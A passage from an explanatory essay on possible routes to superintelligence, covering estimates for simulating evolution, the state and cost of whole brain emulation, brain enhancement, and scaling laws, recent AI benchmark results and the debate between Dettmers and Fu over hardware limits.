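Real models are also imperfect, and Li and Teng calculated how much this matters. Suppose a model's total error, averaged over all worlds, exceeds the ideal predictor's by a small amount η, measured in bits. Its additional prediction errors are then small on average, but in a world whose shortest program is K bits long, they can reach roughly η × 2^K. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, that is about a million.

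The errors can be this large because a model can predict at random in a very unlikely situation with almost no effect on its average performance. In a world where that situation always occurs, the model fails every time. Unsolved research problems may be rare cases of this kind, and a superintelligence would have to be good at them. Li and Teng's results also suggest that training on more examples of rare but important tasks could reduce these errors. Their bound describes the worst case, so experiments are needed to measure how well real models handle unfamiliar problems.

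### Rerunning evolution

Hutter himself raised the possibility that intelligence is too complicated to derive from a short formula in any reasonable time. Evolution may have found, through an enormous amount of computation, something that a clever program would not. Engineers could try to repeat that search inside a computer by simulating a population of animals with simple nervous systems, letting the successful ones reproduce with small random changes, and continuing until intelligence appeared.

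In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate evolution. They started from about 10^19 living insects, which have about 10^24 neurons between them, and raised this to 10^25 neurons to include other animals. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP for each second of activity. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10^37 FLOP a second, or about 3 × 10^44 FLOP in total. Across cruder and more detailed neuron models, their estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP a second.

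Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated a lower total of about 10^41 FLOP in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that their nervous systems averaged 10^4 FLOP a second, comparable to a tiny worm's, and that the process took about 10^16 seconds. This "evolution anchor" was the largest of the report's main estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10%.

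The same gigawatt data centre would need more than two trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. But unlike AIXItl, the simulation is within physical limits. The AI chips in use in early 2025 could perform roughly 10^22 FLOP a second. Davidson and colleagues' limits for chips and energy on Earth would allow that rate to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, at which point the simulation would take about four months. With the best possible conventional chips, it would take around 3,000 years.

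Both estimates count only nervous systems. The animals would also need bodies and surroundings, and nobody knows how detailed these would have to be. If their world were too simple, the animals might thrive without becoming intelligent.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that what selection can achieve depends on the starting population. They imagine creatures that each respond to a number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range, and survive only if they give the right answer. If the first population contains every possible set of responses equally often, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on a new number. Selection works only if the population already favours useful patterns, as real chemistry and biology apparently do. A simulation would have to reproduce enough of that bias.

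### Shortcuts

Engineers could leave out most of what evolution did. They could start with working neurons instead of microbes. They could select directly for problem-solving, while natural selection also had to produce animals that resisted parasites and attracted mates. They wouldn't have to wait 20 years for each generation to grow up, and they could make deliberate improvements instead of relying on random mutations.

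Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that such savings might come to five orders of magnitude, or ten, or 25. Ten would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^31 FLOP, which a hundred one-gigawatt data centres could perform in a little over two years. Twenty-five would reduce it to what a single H100 can do in ten seconds, which is hard to believe. The range is mostly a sign of how little anyone knows about the savings. An engineer who kept replacing parts of evolution with something faster would also end up doing ordinary machine learning, and the estimate would no longer be much of a guide to the computing required.

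The simulation would only need to reach human level. With 10^41 FLOP, a human-level program running at 10^15 FLOP a second could do about 3 × 10^18 years of thinking, compared with the 200,000 years that DeepMind's 20,000 experts put in.

### Would evolution succeed again?

Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but this may have been extraordinarily lucky. Any species that can ask how it came about will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, whether intelligence was almost inevitable or almost impossible. That success alone is therefore weak evidence that a second run would work. If only one planet in 10^30 with simple life ever produced such a species, engineers would need about 10^30 runs, and Cotra's total would rise to 10^71 FLOP.

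Some philosophers reject this reasoning. They hold that people should think it more likely that they live in a universe with many observers, which would make their own existence evidence that intelligence evolves easily. There is no consensus on which view is right, and Shulman and Bostrom note that the strength of the evolutionary argument depends on the answer.

Other species provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. Octopuses and crows both solve complicated problems, but their last common ancestor was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Considerable intelligence has therefore evolved more than once from a very simple nervous system. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so these examples don't show that the step from there to human-level intelligence was easy.

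The timing of evolution is also evidence of how unlikely its steps were. The physicist Brandon Carter considered steps so unlikely that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, which suggests gaps of about that length. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, so on this model there was probably no long series of very unlikely steps between the first neurons and humans, though there may have been one such step.

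If the great strokes of luck came early, such as at the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers who start with simulated neurons would not need to repeat them. If one came in the last few million years, after human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, a faithful simulation would probably get no further than something like a clever ape, and the engineers would have to work out the last step themselves.

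## Could a brain be copied into a computer and then improved?

Whole brain emulation starts with a brain that already works, so it avoids a problem with rerunning evolution, which is that we don't know how much luck the original run needed. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the standard plan, which is to scan a brain in detail, turn the scan into a software model and run the model. They argued that the builders need to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours, but not how the brain as a whole produces intelligence.

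An emulation has to reproduce a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or say it didn't.

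The plan assumes that simple rules can stand in for the brain's workings below some level of detail, much as engineers can simulate a computer's logic without tracking its electrons. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level. Nobody yet knows what that level is, so nobody knows exactly what to scan or how much computing power the model will need.

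### Preserving and scanning the tissue

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images have to show details of 10 to 20 nanometres. Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, stain it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope.

Researchers can map small brains. One laboratory took 21 million images for the map of a fruit fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Researchers have also scanned a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and about the same amount of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery.

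Nobody has scanned a whole mammalian brain at this resolution. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) describes a project to scan ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the whole. Its leaders expect that scanning more than that will require better staining and imaging. X-ray scanning is faster. One consortium has reached a cubic millimetre a minute, enough to scan a human brain in a little over two years, but its target resolution of 300 nanometres is too coarse to trace the wiring.

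Electron microscopes also show the shapes of cells but very few of the molecules that determine how the cells behave. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that makes it swell, sometimes 40 times or more. An ordinary light microscope can then show synapses, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins. In 2025 researchers used it to trace neurons in small pieces of mouse brain about as accurately as with electron microscopy. Nobody has tried it on anything close to the size of a human brain.

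### Tracing the wiring

Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. The first connectome, published in 1986, took 15 years to make and covered a millimetre-long worm with 300 neurons. A connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest yet, a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons.

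The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Making it took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. People have fully checked only about 2% of its neurons. In the human sample, they had checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. Mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes, and checking one from mouse cortex can take 40 hours.

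### What a human connectome would cost

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that checking the traces would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons in 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,400 times the volume. To scale the costs up to a human brain, the table assumes that imaging costs rise with volume and checking costs with the number of neurons.

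| | Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | Whole mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 120,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Raw data at 10 nanometres | 2 petabytes | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| Imaging | Done | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Checking by people | About 2% done | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |

The upper figure for checking is not far below the US economy's annual output. Recent work on fish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron for the whole process, which suggests a similar total of about $9 trillion for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The raw data would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, although compression can already shrink such images by a factor of 128.

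Checking is the cost most likely to fall. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that made checking 84 times as productive on high-quality images. If that gain held for a whole human brain, checking would cost between $100 billion and $310 billion, and imaging would become the larger expense. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or roughly $86 billion for a human connectome. Imaging alone costs $6 to $8 per neuron in the table, so the projection also requires much cheaper imaging.

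### Why the wiring doesn't settle the behaviour

Even a perfect connectome, or wiring diagram of the brain, leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Suppose a signal travels round a loop of neurons. If each trip multiplies its strength by 0.9, only 12% of the signal remains after 20 trips. If each trip multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows almost sevenfold in the same number of trips. Both loops could have the same wiring diagram. A builder therefore also needs to know how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, how readily each cell fires, and how all of this changes with experience.

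Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, but nobody has produced an emulation that does everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not learning. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons in living worms with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted. This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, and a wiring diagram doesn't show these links.

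Fly models have been more encouraging. Researchers used the 2024 connectome and very simple model neurons to correctly predict which cells take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of all 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this simulated fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that no model of the whole fly brain had reproduced the background activity of a resting fly. The wiring seems to reveal the paths of some reflexes, but much less about what a brain does between reflexes or how it learns.

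Recording a living brain could supply the missing numbers, but nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, researchers have recorded a million neurons, around 1% of the brain, at two readings a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Probes in human patients have recorded about 100 neurons at a time. Light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a full recording of a human brain will never be possible.

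They propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then use that relationship to infer function from structure in larger brains. Some evidence suggests this could work. In 2021 a team recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the synapses between them, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. The biggest open question about this route is whether similar rules can predict everything else that matters in a human brain.

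### Running the model

The computing required depends on the level of detail. Most participants in a 2007 workshop that informed Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap expected one of the first three levels in the table to be enough. The last column shows how fast the arithmetic for one brain would run on a one-gigawatt data centre with 1.4 million H100 chips.

| What the model tracks | FLOP a second | Memory (terabytes) | Speed relative to a living brain |
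|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 1,400 times faster |
| Electrical activity within each cell | 10^22 | 10,000 | 7 times slower |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 1 million | 7,000 times slower |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10 million | 70,000 times slower |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^21 times slower |

These figures are far above the 10^15 FLOP per second that Carlsmith considered probably sufficient, because he asked what it would take to match the brain's abilities by any method. An emulation has to copy the brain's own method, including any wasteful parts.

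Real simulations run much more slowly than the arithmetic suggests, because chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In the largest attempt so far, Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. They estimated the wiring statistically from brain scans of the kind hospitals use, so the simulation tested the computers but didn't reproduce any particular person's brain.

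### Does the brain need far more computing?

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Dettmers (2015) estimated that the brain's algorithms need at least 10^21 FLOP a second. His calculation multiplies the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of branches that receive signals, and then by 25 to allow for the effects of recent activity. He concluded that a technological singularity, or runaway progress driven by machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

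Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, objected that most of these quantities should be added, not multiplied. A synapse mainly affects its own branch, and the rest of the cell depends only on a summary of what happens there. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 100 branches, adding gives 10,100 operations instead of a million. Byrnes also argued that a model can store a neuron's current state and update it without reprocessing its history, and that most synapses are inactive at any moment. Together these changes made the total about 50,000 times lower, or 2 × 10^16, though Byrnes warned against treating this as an estimate of what the brain needs.

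Dettmers considered his figure an underestimate, because biologists keep finding that branches, proteins and even genes help process information. An emulation may have to include these processes, but a different program could achieve the same results without them. Byrnes's criticism of the multiplication is convincing, and in December 2025 Byrnes reported being more confident in it than ever. In any case, 10^21 FLOP a second is now within reach, since the chips in a one-gigawatt data centre can do slightly more. Dettmers's other concern, the difficulty of moving data between chips, has held up better.

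### Checking the copy

The last step is to compare the emulation with the living animal. An exact match is unrealistic, because tiny differences grow over time and even the same brain responds differently from one trial to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting errors smaller than this natural variation.

One test, ZAPBench, gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. A model can score well without copying the fish's mechanisms. Stronger tests would switch particular neurons on or off, or put the simulated animal in unfamiliar surroundings, but researchers haven't agreed on a set of them.

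A human emulation would be easier to test in one respect, since people could talk to it and give it problems to solve. To be a useful step towards superintelligence, it would have to think and learn as well as a capable person, but it wouldn't have to be the same person as the donor.

An online summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Stanford researchers instead plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Such a model might predict brain activity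 well but still be more like the diary-trained chatbot than an emulation.

### Would an emulation be superintelligent?

One faithful copy running at normal speed would be no more intelligent than the person it was copied from, so emulations would have to reach DeepMind's standard through speed and numbers. That would take about 200,000 copies of experts running at human speed, or fewer running faster.

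Whether this is feasible depends on how much detail the emulation needs. If spikes and synapses are enough, the arithmetic for 200,000 copies would take about 140 one-gigawatt data centres filled with H100s, which would be a huge but possible project. If the model has to track electrical activity within each cell, that number of copies would take 1.4 million such data centres, which would use around 70 times as much power as humanity does now. The computation needed would probably fall after the first success, since experimenters could remove one detail at a time and see whether the emulation still worked.

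Emulations of experts would already have their training if the scan captured their memories and skills. But each new person would require another scan, so the first group would probably be copies of very few people, which would limit the variety of their ideas. The donors would also have to be dead or willing to die, which could rule out many experts at the height of their abilities.

### Improving a mind that nobody understands

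Running an emulated brain faster or making more copies of it requires no insight into how the mind works, but making each copy cleverer does. The main attraction of emulation is that people can copy a brain without understanding it, but that lack of understanding becomes a disadvantage when they try to make the copy cleverer. Similarly, someone who copies a program without being able to read its code can run it on a faster computer, but would struggle to add a feature.

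An emulation would be much easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could record every simulated neuron, change one thing, and restart from a saved copy if the change did harm. If a change took a month of experience to evaluate, an emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a person would finish the test in about 45 minutes. Some improvements might be simple, because people differ a good deal in ability even though their brains share the same basic design. Others, such as adding neurons, would require working out what to connect them to. If emulations are conscious, many of these experiments would amount to injuring people.

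Research on emulation might also contribute to superintelligence without producing a complete copy of a brain. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns, engineers could use the same method in an ordinary AI system. This would require far less scanning than copying a whole brain, but it would also require an understanding of the brain that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Enhancing living brains

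People could also try to make living brains more capable. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos by their genes might eventually add about 11 IQ points, while Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selection using the genetic predictors then available would add only about 2.5. The children would need 20 years or more to grow up. Brain implants work sooner but do much less. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and has let paralysed patients control a cursor at up to 8 bits a second, whereas the eyes already send the brain millions of bits a second, so a faster connection would do little to help a person think. For these reasons, most writers on superintelligence expect biological enhancement to be slower than AI, though a generation of somewhat more capable scientists could speed up work on every other route.

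## How far can more computing take present methods?

Unlike emulation and enhancement, which start from a working brain, companies train large language models on text, and nobody can work out from the method alone how capable the result will be. The case for scaling therefore rests on formulas researchers have fitted to past training runs, and on what the models from those runs can do.

### The present recipe

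Developers make and run a leading model in roughly five stages:

1. *Pretraining.* They adjust the network's internal settings, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text.
2. *Reinforcement learning.* The model attempts many problems, and the training procedure makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can score the attempt, for example by checking a proof or running a program's tests.
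3. *Longer reasoning.* Before it answers, the model writes out its working, often thousands of words of it, and can drop an approach that fails.
4. *Tools.* Software around the model, called a harness, lets it run code, search the web, operate a computer and keep notes.
5. *Teams.* A program starts many copies of the model, gives them different parts of a job and collects the results.

The first two stages change the model's parameters. The other three use more computation each time the model runs, so an operator can get a better answer to one question without further training.

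### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law relates a model's size and training data to its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the right token about a one-in-seven chance.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

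L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Scaling cannot reduce the loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The table starts with the team's own model, Chinchilla, and multiplies both N and D by ten at each step.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
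|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

With the scaling law's original constants, each hundredfold increase in computation halves the gap between a model's loss (its prediction error) and the minimum that scaling can approach. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in 2024, and with their values the same increase cuts the gap by a factor of about 2.3.

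The formula predicts loss rather than abilities, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. A steady fall in errors can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly. But nobody has a formula that converts loss into the error rate for a step in, say, drug design, and some tasks may need something that better text prediction never provides.

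Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though they cite cases where simple ones failed. To forecast abilities, they favour "benchmark stitching", which puts the results of many tests on one scale and extrapolates from the combined results. They think steady exponential growth in computation could produce linear growth in abilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

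### How fast the inputs grow

DeepMind's estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year combines three factors with different track records. The computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year for about a decade. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of 3.75-fold, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. The third factor, a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, comes from measurements such as the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

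If all three trends continued, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. Suppose companies spend $500 billion on AI hardware this year. If that amount multiplied by 2.5 every year, they would spend about $20 trillion four years from now and $120 trillion six years from now, roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year. The algorithm factor is the hardest to measure, with estimates from 3 to 6. It also depends partly on the other factors, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and slower growth in hardware would probably mean fewer experiments.

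Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices that companies charge for a given level of performance have recently fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on one estimate and 13 on another. So whatever the best systems can do now at great expense will probably become cheap, even if the best systems stop improving.

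### The record of 2025 and 2026

AI has improved fastest in mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

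Epoch has since moved on to questions that people haven't answered either. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget.

AI also settled some well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. The fluid-flow result that Genewein and colleagues cite came from OpenAI. It shows that when an outside force acts on the fluid, a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proofs about the Unique Games Conjecture and the exponent of matrix multiplication, which Aaronson and Maier discuss, came in October and November.

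The usual measure of AI's ability in software is how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the testing organisation METR estimated that the best model could complete half of the tasks that took people about an hour, and that this task length had been doubling every seven months. Three more doublings would bring it to eight hours, a working day, by December 2026. The leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has held or sped up. Genewein and colleagues mention a much larger job, in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

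AI models have improved more slowly at operating an ordinary computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Superhuman at proofs, below an employee at office work

In 2026, AI settled some mathematical problems that researchers had worked on for decades, so it arguably now meets DeepMind's standard for superintelligence on those problems. But the definition requires meeting that standard on virtually all tasks, and the latest results on other tasks are far lower.

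*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on demanding work in chip design, biology, finance, law, materials science and several other fields. The best model scored 12%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Meeting that standard would be much easier than outperforming 20,000 experts.

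Reinforcement learning may explain part of this pattern. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, so a model can practise on millions of them. Judging a research report takes an expert's time, and testing a new material takes a laboratory. Results are uneven even within computing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 on its index for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

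A low score on a new test is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since scores on FrontierMath rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. But if reinforcement learning explains that rise, work that takes a lot of effort to judge should improve more slowly than mathematics did.

High scores also need careful interpretation, because they can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. Astra did well by either figure, but the large gap suggests that a good part of the higher score came from how OpenAI set up the run.

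### Will the data run out?

The last row of the scaling table requires 140 trillion tokens of text, and one more step would require 1,400 trillion. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that people had published about 300 trillion usable tokens, and expected developers to use them up between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can partly get round this by having models produce training data. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how a small team at the Allen Institute for AI did this with 32 graphics chips (GPUs). The team chose a random function in a working program and told a model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it, though usually there was none. The model typically found something worth improving and changed the code. It then wrote a bug report for its change and made a second attempt starting from that report. The team used the overlap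 between the two attempts as a rough check on quality. A mid-sized model trained this way on one organisation's private code could match or beat the model that generated the data.

That method suits code, which a model can read, change and compare very easily. Data about the physical world is harder to collect, and Dettmers expects the expense of collecting it to limit robots' impact. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that models still can't learn from video nearly as well as from text. It also says that continuing the recent trend in reinforcement learning would cost more than anyone is likely to pay. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful, and think the shift from scarce text to data from models' own activity in simulations and the real world may be relatively smooth.

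A shortage of text probably won't stop progress in subjects where computers can generate and check examples, but it could hold models back where each example requires an experiment.

### Money and power

According to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, total capital spending on AI is expected to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. The guest, chip analyst Dylan Patel, discussed whether borrowing on this scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. Yet $10 trillion is less than the past trend requires. If spending started at $500 billion in 2026 and grew 2.5-fold each year, the total by 2030 would be about $32 trillion. Patel's figure is therefore compatible with a marked slowdown in spending growth.

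The power needed for the largest training run would also grow about 2.7 times a year if the computing used in such runs keeps growing fourfold a year and chips do 1.5 times as much computing per watt each year. A run that needs one gigawatt in 2026 would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, a tenth of average US electricity use. Companies could reduce the peak demand by training for longer, or spread it over several sites. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch judged power to be the tightest of the constraints they examined, but still thought that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030.

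### Dettmers on the end of scaling

*Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers's essay of December 10, 2025, argues that most writers on superintelligence forget that computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to where it does the arithmetic, and moving data gets harder with distance. The small memory next to a processor's core uses the same technology as the larger memories further out, but is much faster because it is closer. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data. According to Dettmers, engineers could easily build a chip with far more capacity for arithmetic than today's, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

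A rough calculation for Nvidia's H100 chip shows how memory speed limits a language model's output. The chip can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To produce one token with a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, it has to read all 70 billion bytes, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so with a single user the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid this waste by handling around 150 requests together, so that each pass through the memory serves all of them. This raises total output about 150 times, but each user still gets at most 48 tokens a second. Splitting the model over several chips speeds up the reading but adds traffic between chips.

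Dettmers thinks GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers accepts scaling laws and holds that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources, much as in the table above. He argues that for years better chips supplied that growth, so companies got steady progress for a steadily rising budget, but that without better chips the budget itself has to grow exponentially. He concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

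Dettmers's point about budgets is hard to dispute given the spending arithmetic above. His claim that chips have stopped improving is weaker. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as the H100. Engineers may never achieve all of that, but a few more doublings would keep scaling affordable for longer. Dettmers also expects little from better algorithms, because he regards the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, as close to physically optimal. Measured algorithmic gains of 3 to 6 times a year count against this view unless they stop soon.

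### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later, and the company's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his reply. Fu pointed out that recent training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, and that chips serving users often used less than 10%. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest. He also called existing models a "lagging indicator", because they were trained on older chips and did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

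The first point allows only limited improvement. Using the chips fully, instead of at today's 20%, would give a fivefold gain, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic might double that. Together these would give the order of magnitude that Fu hoped to gain. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth, so it would postpone the limit that Dettmers described but not remove it. The second point was a prediction that could be checked against later models.

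The two met in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* They still disagreed about hardware, but both thought AI agents were already very useful. Dettmers had just published an essay, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, though he admitted in it that he had spent more than 100 hours automating his email and found that plain Gmail was faster.

### What 2026 has shown so far

GPT-6 Astra is the kind of model Fu was waiting for. 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. If each of 100,000 chips could do 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second, and the run used 20% to 40% of that capacity for three months, the total would be 4 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 to 40 times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

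The results don't clearly favour either man. Astra saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a broad index of tests, the same as its predecessor and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports a modest gain on Epoch's index, from 162 to 166. Astra needed a third as many tokens as its predecessor for coding work, but OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for each token.

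OpenAI changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and much else at the same time, so we can't tell from these scores how much the larger pretraining run contributed. Dettmers's two years also don't end until December 2027.

The evidence on hardware partly supports both Fu and Dettmers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measured significant speed gains for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in the weeks after its release, when engineers rewrote the software that runs it. That supports Fu's view that software leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. An earlier comparison by the same firm, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), somewhat favours Dettmers. It found the advantage of Nvidia's newer generation less straightforward than Nvidia suggests once cost and reliability are considered as well as speed. The newer machine gets part of its advantage by linking 72 GPUs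 closely in one rack, a kind of improvement that Dettmers expects to run out soon.

### How many copies could run at once?

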